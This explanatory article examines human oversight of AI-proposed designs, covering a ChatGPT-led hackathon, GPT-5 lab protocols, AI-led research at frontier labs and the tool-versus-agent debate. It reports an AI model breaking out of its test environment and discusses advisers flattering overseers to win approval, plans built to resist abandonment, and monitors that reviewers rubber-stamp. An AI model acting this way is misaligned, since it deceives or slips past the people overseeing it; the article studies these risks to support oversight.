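# Human oversight when AI systems propose designs that people build

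## How AI systems came to propose what people build

An AI-proposed design is a specification, plan, drawing, laboratory protocol or code change that an AI model produces and that people may adopt and build. Engineers have long used optimisation software to suggest shapes and materials. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, greatly widened the range of designs that software can propose. A single model can suggest a spring mechanism, a mixture of enzymes, or a change to the code that will train its successor. In most cases, a person still decides whether to go ahead with the design.

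Two roles matter for that decision. The builder turns a design into a working thing, by hand or by directing tools. The reviewer judges a design or a finished change and can refuse it. Often one person does both jobs. People have meaningful human control when they understand a proposal well enough to judge it, have the time and authority to refuse it, and can change the result by refusing. Some of these conditions can hold without the others. In 2023, a small engineering contest in Norway deliberately removed the authority to refuse.

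### A contest with ChatGPT in charge

*ChatGPT as an inventor* (Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues, 2024) describes a 48-hour hackathon at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in October 2023. Six teams of two each had about $30 and a well-equipped workshop to build a free-standing device that would fire a foam Nerf dart as far as possible. Each team got one shot at the end. Five teams were fifth-year mechanical engineering students who designed whatever they liked. The sixth team, two newly graduated engineers, left every decision to ChatGPT. In their opening message, they told ChatGPT that they would act as its "arms and feet" and that it should choose the concepts, give the building instructions and call them out if they added ideas of their own.

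ChatGPT's team came second with a dart that flew 14.8 metres, against 37.66 for the winners and 8.07 for third place. The ranking deserves only modest weight, because cold weather on the day spoiled the rubber and silicone parts of two rival launchers, one of which reached only six centimetres. Still, the design worked, and some of the engineering was sound. When the builders reported that a compressed spring bent sideways, ChatGPT correctly identified buckling and told them to enclose the spring in a close-fitting tube.

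ChatGPT made several mistakes. It first chose a launcher driven by air pressure, the principle behind the winning design, but switched to springs after one attempt, when the builders reported a broken bicycle pump and a coupling that did not fit. The workshop had 3D printers and milling machines that might have solved the problem. ChatGPT also specified a battery-powered motor to pull out a firing pin that a person could have pulled by hand. One of the student teams ended up with the same motorised trigger, possibly by copying. Once the spring launcher's range levelled off, ChatGPT kept proposing refinements, including changes to the dart that the rules forbade. It moved to another concept only after the builders, at the organisers' request, wrote that they wanted to try one. ChatGPT therefore did not direct the design entirely on its own, though people steered it only once, when little time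 was left to use the new idea.

The two builders were competent and recognised many of the mistakes as they worked, but they built the designs anyway. They told the organisers they were embarrassed by what they were making, because they understood that some of the ideas were unnecessary and bad, and they could not tell the other teams whose ideas they were. Ege and colleagues concluded that a minimum of critical thinking by the builders would have drastically improved the result. That seems likely, but the study did not test it, because no team worked from ChatGPT's proposals with permission to object.

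The technology is now out of date. The builders used GPT-4, switching for a while to the older GPT-3.5 when they hit a usage limit, and the researchers expected the model's poor memory and reasoning to improve. The design faults are therefore no guide to the systems of late 2026, but the arrangement, in which capable builders had no veto, has dated much less.

### Laboratory protocols from GPT-5

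A newer case has the same structure, with a stronger model and a better result. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* reported work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to take them up and copy them. In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variants of the joining reaction. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies and uploaded the numbers, and the best results went into the next prompt. The work ran for five rounds and 44 reactions. In a separate single batch, GPT-5 made 13 proposals for the step in which bacteria take up the DNA. The prompts were otherwise fixed, and the scientists added no ideas apart from clarifying questions.

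The combined protocol yielded 79 times as many verified clones from the same amount of DNA. Most of that gain came from one simple change in handling. GPT-5 proposed spinning the bacteria down in a centrifuge, removing half the liquid and resuspending the cells before adding the DNA, which improved uptake about 36-fold. Biologists generally avoid such handling because they regard these cells as fragile. The lack of a veto let bad ideas through in the hackathon, but here a scientist with a veto and ordinary laboratory habits might well have rejected that proposal, and most of the gain would have been lost.

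Measurement protected the cloning work from bad proposals. The first screen tested each variant only once, and when the scientists retested the eight best joining reactions, many of the apparent improvements shrank. The strongest improvement that held up came from the fifth round. People had also limited the danger by choosing a harmless experimental system and a narrow task before GPT-5 proposed anything.

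A robot can also be the builder in such a loop. The company Robot on Rails worked with Red Queen Bio on a robot that carries out protocols written in plain English. On one of GPT-5's early protocols, the robot achieved a 2.13-fold improvement over the standard method, compared with 2.39-fold when people ran it, but the robot produced roughly a tenth as many colonies overall.

### Where a person can refuse

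Work on an AI-proposed design has seven steps, and a person can say no at each one. The table shows what a refusal means at each step and who could refuse in the two cases.

| Step | What a refusal looks like | Nerf-dart hackathon | GPT-5 cloning work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Declining or narrowing the task | Organisers | OpenAI and Red Queen Bio |
| Propose | Ruling out kinds of solution in advance | ChatGPT, within the contest rules | GPT-5, within limits in the prompt |
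| Select | Choosing a different candidate | ChatGPT, apart from one prompted change | Scores from the previous round |
| Review | Rejecting the design before work starts | Nobody | Nobody |
| Build | Stopping partway | Two engineers who had agreed not to object | Scientists, and a robot in one trial |
| Test | Reporting that it fails | The builders, who passed results to ChatGPT | Scientists, with repeat experiments |
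| Release | Withholding the finished thing | One public shot | OpenAI, which published the results |

Refusing a design early saves time and materials, but the person deciding has only a description to go on. By the testing step, people can see how the design behaves, but the time and materials have already been used. An organisation can turn any of these steps into a decision gate, a point at which work stops until a person makes a recorded choice. Without a gate, a builder who has doubts has to interrupt work already under way.

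How much people learn while building something depends on how they build it. In both cases above, people built by hand, handling every part or test tube. Software developers now more often describe the result they want to a coding agent, a model that can write, run and correct code by itself, and redirect it as it works. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 such sessions with its agent Claude Code, from some 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. According to a field report on ageing scientific software, described in The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, much of the researchers' work with these agents shifted from writing code to verifying results.

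In other cases, people only approve or reject a finished change. Some developers expect people to become even less involved. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, described a stage of adoption in which hundreds or thousands of agents run, mostly started by Claude, and people "monitor by exception". Nobody would look at most of the work unless something drew attention to it.

Most of the recent evidence on how people check AI output comes from software, so it concerns people who direct an AI or only approve its output. Some of it should also apply to people who build by hand. An engineer reviewing a proposed bracket and a programmer reviewing a proposed code change are both judging an answer that looks finished and that they did not work out themselves, often in a hurry.

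Other software findings apply less well to physical building. Coding agents can produce changes faster than anyone reads them, but a cloning experiment takes a day or two whether a person or an AI designed it. The hackathon builders learned that the spring buckled when they compressed it, whereas someone who reads a code change without running it gets no comparable warning. Developers can also usually reverse a software change, but a builder can't undo a cut in metal. The software findings are therefore probably most useful just before hand-building starts, when the builder is reading the design as a developer would read a code change.

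### The vocabulary of checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose a model specifies a 6 mm bolt, but the load table on the engineer's desk calls for 8 mm. An engineer who orders the 6 mm bolt anyway, assuming the model accounted for the load, shows automation bias. Psychologists were already running experiments on it by 1996. The hackathon is not an example of automation bias, because the builders had agreed to follow instructions and did not believe in the motorised trigger.

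Anchoring means judging less independently under the influence of an answer seen earlier. For example, an engineer working from scratch might calculate a wall thickness of 7 mm. If the same engineer first reads a model's proposal for 4 mm, they might decide that it looks thin and settle on 5 mm. They have rejected the model's number but still moved most of the way towards it. Anchoring of this kind is hard to spot because the record shows that the reviewer disagreed.

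Over-reliance is following bad machine advice, such as ordering the undersized bolt. Under-reliance is ignoring good advice, as a reviewer would have done by rejecting GPT-5's centrifuge step because the cells are supposed to be fragile. A reviewer who rejects everything never over-relies, so researchers who give people only bad suggestions cannot tell a careful reviewer from a stubborn one.

The remaining terms come from software. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that others can review before it is merged (added to the common version). In code review, someone other than the author reads and approves the change. For example, a coding agent fixing a crash in the program that schedules experiments might edit three files and open a pull request. A colleague reads the changed lines, asks why a time limit has doubled, and merges the change once it is corrected.

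Pull requests record who approved what, so researchers can easily count them, but they can be the wrong unit. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that one meaningful piece of AI research may now consist of many pull requests or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. Reviewers could approve every part without anyone judging the work as a whole.

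### How much of AI research AI now leads

This has gone furthest in AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into finding and prioritising ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. The most visible shift is in coding. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Models are also starting to choose what to try. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

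In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. By the company's definition, to lead, Claude must complete "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". More than 90% of the work was rated "AI collaborates" or higher, and none of it ran fully autonomously.

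That definition covers a wide range of human involvement. It fits a researcher who follows a run closely and redirects it twice, and in practice it might also fit one who reads the summary and approves. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the definition does not require the person to understand the work. The 26% therefore measures how much work has moved from people to AI systems, but not how well anyone checks it.

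The method is also partly circular, because Claude models assessed how much of the work Claude does. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how each kind of task gets done, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. The same report describes automated monitors that flag around 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for a closer look, of which about 50 go to a human. The monitors are meant to catch dangerous actions, not weak designs, so these figures don't show how many research results people read, but they give an idea of the proportions involved.

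OpenAI's description of the human part of its research fits the seven steps fairly well. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI says people choose the research goals, pick the ideas and findings worth following up, and make the final decision on whether to scale up, halt or deploy a system. These tasks correspond to the goal, selection and release steps, and do not include building.

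OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimates. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. These percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, because OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed alone, while Anthropic graded who does most of the work.

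Both companies were measuring themselves. The closest to an outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that, according to the assessment, Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

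A faster pace changes how much checking the work needs. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI-driven research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap because agents generate more experiments, code and decisions each week, and researchers who no longer do the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Automation can also narrow the gap because agents leave extensive logs and free up time for review, though people may just as easily spend that time on more research. Bodkin and colleagues find that in leading open-source AI projects, the volume of code has risen while human review comments per line have fallen.

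## The view that a person who decides and builds keeps control

Supporters of this view think an AI system that only proposes designs is much safer than one that acts, because nothing happens until a person decides to build. A reviewer can reject the proposal, and a builder who accepts it can still stop halfway. They often add that checking a design is easier than producing one, and that engineers feel professionally responsible for the designs they sign.

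Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the best-known statement of this view in May 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI more capable than people, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost, contains the full argument.

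### Displaying instead of executing

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another. Google Maps is "a tool, generating information and then displaying it", Karnofsky wrote, and it has no reason to trick anybody.

Karnofsky compared two kinds of program, agents and tools. Both start by calculating which action, A, would maximise some parameter, P, given a data set, D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including A, its probable effects along the way, and other actions that scored well. Programmers can replace one final step with the other wherever the calculation is a separate step, which Karnofsky thought was the case in nearly all modern software. A tool might misinterpret the question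 and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deception, because its program contains no instruction to bring about a high value of P.

One objection Karnofsky had already heard was that a tool would have to act to gather data. He answered that it could treat its existing data as fixed and tell people what further data to collect and why. Another was that a self-improving AI would inevitably become an agent. He thought a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving people with a better tool.

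In a later exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky turned the idea into a procedure. Developers write a program that computes a plan, prints it and answers questions about its effects, but contains no code for carrying it out. They examine the plan, adjust the program if the plan looks destructive, and implement an acceptable plan by other means. They repeat this until the program reliably produces safe plans, at which point, he wrote, "more automation may be called for". He therefore saw human approval partly as a way of testing the software, and expected people to give some of it up once the program had proved reliable.

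In the Norwegian hackathon, ChatGPT was a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because it only displayed instructions. But the two builders restored the "execute" step by promising to follow those instructions. Removing a program's ability to act is therefore not enough to give people control, and someone must also be free to refuse its instructions.

Karnofsky later put less weight on the distinction. He had once thought it might explain why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the risks, but he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that getting to know the field had changed his view of those experts. In *Keep The Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defends the idea, arguing that controllable "Tool AI" could provide almost everything people want from AI without systems that rival or replace humans.

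### Competing proposals and separate critics

Karnofsky described one program and one reader. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, instead described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a limited task. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could keep improving without any single system that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals.

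Drexler later called the arrangement an "open agency". Varied models generate proposals, separate critics help people choose among them, and a range of agents carry out the chosen plan within set budgets and schedules. He had large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He thought a single agent might be fine for driving a car.

Suppose a town wants a footbridge over a stream. Under Drexler's scheme, the work might go like this:

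1. The town engineer describes the bridge in ordinary language, with a few sketches. One system turns the description into a formal specification covering span, load, flood clearance and budget. The engineer notices that it leaves out wheelchair access and corrects it.
2. Several models generate designs, simulate them, score them against the specification and discard most of them. A steel truss, a timber arch and a cheap aluminium span remain.
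3. Other models look for faults. One simulates a crowd walking in step and finds that the aluminium bridge sways. Another estimates thirty years of maintenance and finds that the steel bridge costs more than it first appeared to.
4. The engineer and the council compare the costs, benefits and risks. They choose the timber arch, though they could have sent all three designs back.
5. One agent produces the construction drawings, and another orders timber up to a fixed sum. Neither has authority to change the design. A contractor builds the bridge.
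6. Inspectors and monitoring software check how the bridge performs. The town revises its plans if something is wrong, and the results go into a library for future designs.

The town is trying to get a bridge its residents want, so finding out what they want is part of the design work, and Drexler didn't think the human steps held the process back. He also thought institutions already worked this way. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his more recent summary of these ideas, he points out that people have sent spacecraft to the Moon although no one person understood everything involved. That comparison supports dividing up the work, but it also lowers the standard of understanding. Someone understood each valve in a Moon rocket, whereas there might be parts of the footbridge's timber arch that no person has worked through.

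The 2019 report also contains a more technical argument about whether an AI adviser would try to manipulate the person it advises. Drexler gives it in words, but it is easy to put in symbols. Let *q* be the probability that a client accepts some advice, *V* the value of the result if they follow it, and *V₀* the value if they don't. An adviser that maximises results will maximise

*qV* + (1 − *q*)*V₀*.

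As long as *V* is larger than *V₀*, the adviser can increase this sum by being more persuasive, which raises *q*. An adviser that maximises results given that the client accepts will maximise only *V*, so changing *q* has no effect on its objective.

Suppose the timber bridge is worth 10 if the town builds it and 0 if the town refuses. The town approves it 50% of the time after a plain description and 90% of the time after a flattering one. Under the first objective, the plain description scores 5 and the flattering one 9. Under the second, both score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by flattering.

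This seems right, but it removes only one reason for misleading people. The adviser can still be wrong about *V*, and the system's builders have to choose the second objective. Drexler expected competition often to favour the first, since the most popular adviser may be the most appealing one. A company that trains its design model on customers' approval of its proposals has chosen something close to the first objective, perhaps without realising it.

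### Approval and assistance in AI development

Prominent computer scientists have applied the same principle to AI systems that develop AI. Researchers from China and the West met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that AI systems should not be able to copy or upgrade themselves, or build new systems that are at least as capable, "without explicit human approval and assistance". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

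"Approval" means that a person decides, and "assistance" means that a person takes part in the building. The signatories wrote that no system should "be able to" do these things without both. To meet that standard, a laboratory would have to ensure that its models cannot do some necessary part of the work. Just telling them to wait for permission would not be enough.

Drexler required less human involvement in AI research than the Beijing signatories did. He distinguished participating in the research, which can slow it down, from guiding it (setting goals and assessing results) and monitoring it (watching for trouble and stepping in). He argued that people could guide and monitor from outside the main research loop, so they could leave the loop without giving up safety. His reasoning depended on basic research being separate from applications, since a new training method doesn't affect the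 outside world until someone puts it in a product.

That separation looks less secure now that the systems doing the research can act on the computers around them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, though no one had turned it into an application for fixing test environments. The page cites the case to support a broader claim that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their developers intended. One incident can't establish that claim, but it counts against assuming that a system under development will stay in the "propose" role because someone assigned it.

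Current practice meets the Beijing standard only if the standard is read generously. When Claude "leads" a research task in Anthropic's sense, a person still gives approval, but it is less clear how much that person still assists. The Beijing statement leaves open how much the approver must understand and whether one approval can cover a thousand experiments. Its signatories also put the burden on developers to show that their systems would stay within the limits, for instance through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. A follow-up IDAIS statement from September 2024, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would have developers demonstrate this to their national authorities.

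### What a displayed plan leaves out

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in 2012 in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objecting that "show the user a plan" is simple in English but very hard to specify in a program. He did not deny that a system that only makes plans might turn out to be the best approach.

Part of the difficulty is that the system searches only some of the possible designs. Even a route planner doesn't compare every possible route. Yudkowsky said he would start with A*, a standard method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. Some faster versions don't guarantee the best route, but their answer is still within a known factor of it. Open-ended problems have no such guarantee. The system returns a good answer at best, and which one it returns depends partly on what its algorithm generates most easily. The footbridge engineer who sees three designs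 can't tell that the search narrowly missed a better fourth.

The competing proposals in Drexler's scheme help a lot with this. If several models search in different ways, only one of them has to find the fourth design. Competing proposals help less if the models are near copies of each other, which the scheme doesn't rule out. Drexler noted that an open agency describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so one large model could in principle fill them all.

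Yudkowsky also doubted that a system could explain its ranking. If Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, recommended moving a pawn, the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Any explanation short enough to read would omit almost all of it. Critics partly solve this problem, because refuting a bad move can take far less space than justifying a good one. If the pawn move loses a rook in four moves, a rival program can show those four moves. Similarly, one simulation of a swaying deck is enough to reject the aluminium bridge. But if the critics find no flaw, the engineer still can't conclude that the design has none.

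The hardest part of Yudkowsky's reply concerns consequences that nobody thinks to mention. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A system that doesn't know people value music may not list the loss as an effect. It can't list every effect either, because every action has too many for anyone to read. Karnofsky's program was supposed to answer questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?", but a person has to know what to put in the blank. The footbridge's supports might redirect the current and slowly wash away a garden downstream, and an engineer who never asks about gardens may not find out.

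Drexler replied to this too, suggesting that developers could train models on news, law, fiction and other records of what people approve and disapprove of, then use them to flag effects that people would mind. Such a model would probably flag the grandmother's music. It would flag the garden only if some other part of the system had predicted the erosion, and Drexler acknowledged that models of approval could miss unintended consequences that nobody had predicted. The AI critics he proposed therefore protect people fairly well from effects that the system predicts but omits from its summary, and much less well from effects that none of the models predicts.

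Karnofsky responded that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome such problems. He could not follow Google Maps's internal calculations, but its map let him understand and judge the result. Yudkowsky countered with the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to work out why it recommended a particular film. The exchange ended with Karnofsky suspecting that the entry's makers had good ways of finding out, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

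Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not got far in stating it precisely.

### When the options are hard to understand

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considered whether people could judge the plans a tool proposed. In the simple version of Karnofsky's proposal, a tool asked to prevent human suffering might list "kill all humans" and "cure all diseases", and people would pick the second. Armstrong thought real plans would instead consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory, running a certain algorithm and emailing a certain politician. Each step could look harmless, and people would depend on the system's summary to learn what the whole plan would do, so Armstrong wrote, "It seems that the summary ability is nearly the entirety of the problem!"

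People can't easily make the summaries accurate by comparing them and rewarding the better ones, because they don't know what the summaries are supposed to describe. If the system scores a summary by how people react to it, a terrible plan with an attractive description scores well. Armstrong suggested training on small problems where people know the right answer, along with spot checks. He thought this would be better than letting an agent act freely, but would add little security.

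Drexler's scheme gives the reader a second account of each plan, from a critic whose job is to find fault with it. He also thought badly explained plans were good candidates for rejection. The critic can counter a flattering summary when it can point to something the reader can check. The footbridge engineer, for example, can look at the sway simulation or ask for a scale model. But if the proposing model and the critic disagree about something the engineer can't follow, the engineer has to judge which one sounds more convincing, and the second account helps only slightly. So Armstrong's objection still stands for designs whose important effects are beyond both the reader's expertise and any practical test.

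Armstrong also considered plans that people build themselves. If a plan's harm became obvious early on, people would stop, so the plan would fail. He saw this as a real difference between tools and agents, but he concluded that a system searching for plans that succeed will favour ones that people don't want to stop, at least until it is too late. Hands-on building therefore protects people best against faults that show up early, like the bending spring in the hackathon, and gives them little protection against a fault that appears after the bridge opens.

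Applying Drexler's argument about advice can probably weaken the pressure on an AI system to propose plans that are hard to abandon. If the system scores each plan on the assumption that people will complete it, making a plan hard to abandon doesn't raise its score. Someone still has to build the system that way, and a plan may be hard to stop for ordinary reasons, such as concrete that has already set.

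In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong added that the best plan will often use the AI itself, since the AI is one of its owner's most effective resources. The footbridge designer might recommend that the same system supervise construction and manage maintenance. A search for efficiency could lead to this recommendation even if the system has no harmful aim. Drexler's fixed budgets and limited authority directly address this problem, provided that the people who set the limits don't relax them whenever a proposal shows that doing so would save money.

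### Why competition removes the person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that even a well-informed person would not stay in the process for long, because organisations that remove people would outperform those that keep them.

The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If human review takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. In Branwen's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, so speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed.

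The law implies that pressure to skip the footbridge's review grows as design gets faster. Suppose design takes eight weeks and review takes two. Skipping review would save a fifth of the time before construction. If AI cuts design to two days, the same two-week review takes up nearly nine-tenths of that time. Construction still takes months, so the town would gain little by skipping review, but a software company that can release a change within minutes would gain much more.

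Branwen also used the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help to prepare openings. Chess is unusually well suited to removing people, since the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on who won. A town that lets a machine pick its bridge design has no comparable way to tell whether the choice was good.

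Branwen saw advantages in agents beyond speed. He argued that a system that can choose its own experiments and data will learn more than one that only receives them, and that an agent can always do what a tool does by not acting. This argument is a bigger problem for Karnofsky than for Drexler, whose scheme already includes agents with limited tasks. People can also provide some of the benefit by running the experiments a system proposes. GPT-5 learned from each round of the cloning work because scientists carried out its experiments and returned the results, though a fully automated laboratory might have completed more rounds.

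Karnofsky argued that anyone who released a powerful agent to get ahead of competitors would be ignoring ordinary caution, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. This argument made more sense when agents seemed like a reckless exception than it does now that companies sell them as ordinary products.

Drexler argued that people could benefit from a machine's judgement without handing over the choice, because "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options". He accepted that machines would take over decisions where speed is critical, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. But strategic decisions play out over months or years, so a delay of a few hours for human thought does little harm. He expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority, partly because they would want to.

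So far, events fit Drexler's distinction reasonably well. Coding agents now make many small choices that no person approves, while OpenAI says people still choose its research goals and decide what to scale up or deploy. But Drexler's use of critics and competing proposals doesn't answer Branwen's objection, because it gives a person more to read, which makes the human step slower and more tempting to skip. Many small choices can also add up to a large result that no user chose. Branwen pointed out that route-planning apps, Karnofsky's own example of a safe tool, have drawn complaints for making traffic worse in some places, although each driver was free to ignore the directions.

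Drexler also allowed that a leader under time pressure could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make "a quick, gut choice". The leader would still have the authority to refuse, but would be relying on the models and critics to have already removed the dangerous options, and would probably not notice if they had missed one.

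## The view that approval without understanding is not control

Some researchers think the authority to refuse is worth little unless the person who has it can tell a bad option from a good one, and they expect that ability to fade. Branwen predicted that competition would push people out of the process, whereas these researchers expect people to keep their veto but approve a growing amount of work that they understand less and less.

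### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers often thought of a plant's human operator as unreliable. They automated what they could and left the operator the rest, which usually meant watching the system and taking over when it failed.

Taking over requires skill, and people lose skills they don't practise. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become a beginner again. And because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

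Knowledge fades in a similar way. People most easily recall what they often use, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained from years of running plants by hand, and that later supervisors would never acquire those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, and those who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

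Simply watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in asking operators to check a computer that was used because it made better decisions than they did. They could judge only whether its decisions seemed acceptable, and if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it was unclear why that judgement should be good enough to check them. She called this "an impossible task". GPT-5's centrifuge step is an example from design, since biologists' ordinary judgement was a poor guide to it.

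Her remedies mostly involved practice. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or train on a simulator. If people had to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed people could follow, even if that was less efficient. She added that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because ordinary work would give their operators the least practice.

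### How checking AI could weaken the person who checks

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent weakens the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

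An agent produces plans, reasoning, files and requests for permission faster than its user can read them, and the user is also trying to do their own work. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Corrections create more to review. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), developers said they had to review the code again after every fix because the agent might have changed something else.

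When reviewers have more material, they have less time for each item. Some of the best evidence on the effects of this comes from US patent examiners. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed examiners through their careers, using 1.4 million applications. Examiners get less time per application when they are promoted. In artificial intelligence, for example, they get about 45 hours at a junior grade and 23 at a senior one. As their time fell by roughly half, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, and their grant rate rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. The additional patents were probably weaker, since patents granted after an examiner's promotion were renewed less often and cited less by later patents.

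The study compared examiners with their own earlier behaviour, so differences between strict and lenient examiners can't alone explain the result. Only some promotions also reduced supervision. The direction of the effect makes sense because an examiner who gives no reason for refusal must grant the patent, so lack of time leads to approval. Many code reviews have a similar default, with the reviewer approving a change unless they find something wrong with it.

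People with little time look for quicker signs of quality. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that many treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of its work, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed summaries. Developers tended to trust the agent on subjects they knew little about. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding they "looked legit".

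Passing tests is real evidence, but relying on shortcuts like this can create false confidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would reveal particular faults.

People who rely on summaries gradually lose track of the work itself. Psychologists call this a loss of "situation awareness", which means noticing what is going on in a system and understanding it. One developer spent quite a while working out where to make a very small change, something like a font size, because an agent had written the code.

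Over a longer period, reviewers may also lose skill. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year studying AI software that proposes radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. Clinicians review and adjust each plan before treatment, after which mistakes can't be undone. Planning became 15% faster and clinicians reported more confidence. But after some months, one specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly.

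The study drew on interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked. It is good evidence that experienced people noticed a change in themselves, but weaker evidence that their treatment plans got worse. Few studies have measured lost skill directly, and their results are mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found one study in which doctors detected fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after their clinics had introduced it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss in a Norwegian trial.

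Mitchell and colleagues think these effects could also feed back into the AI systems. Companies train models partly on human ratings and often judge agents by whether users approve of the results. An alert reviewer might reject a vague plan that a tired one accepts because it reads smoothly. If developers treat the tired reviewer's approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this. The next reviewer will then have even less reason to slow down. Drexler described the same pressure on AI advisers.

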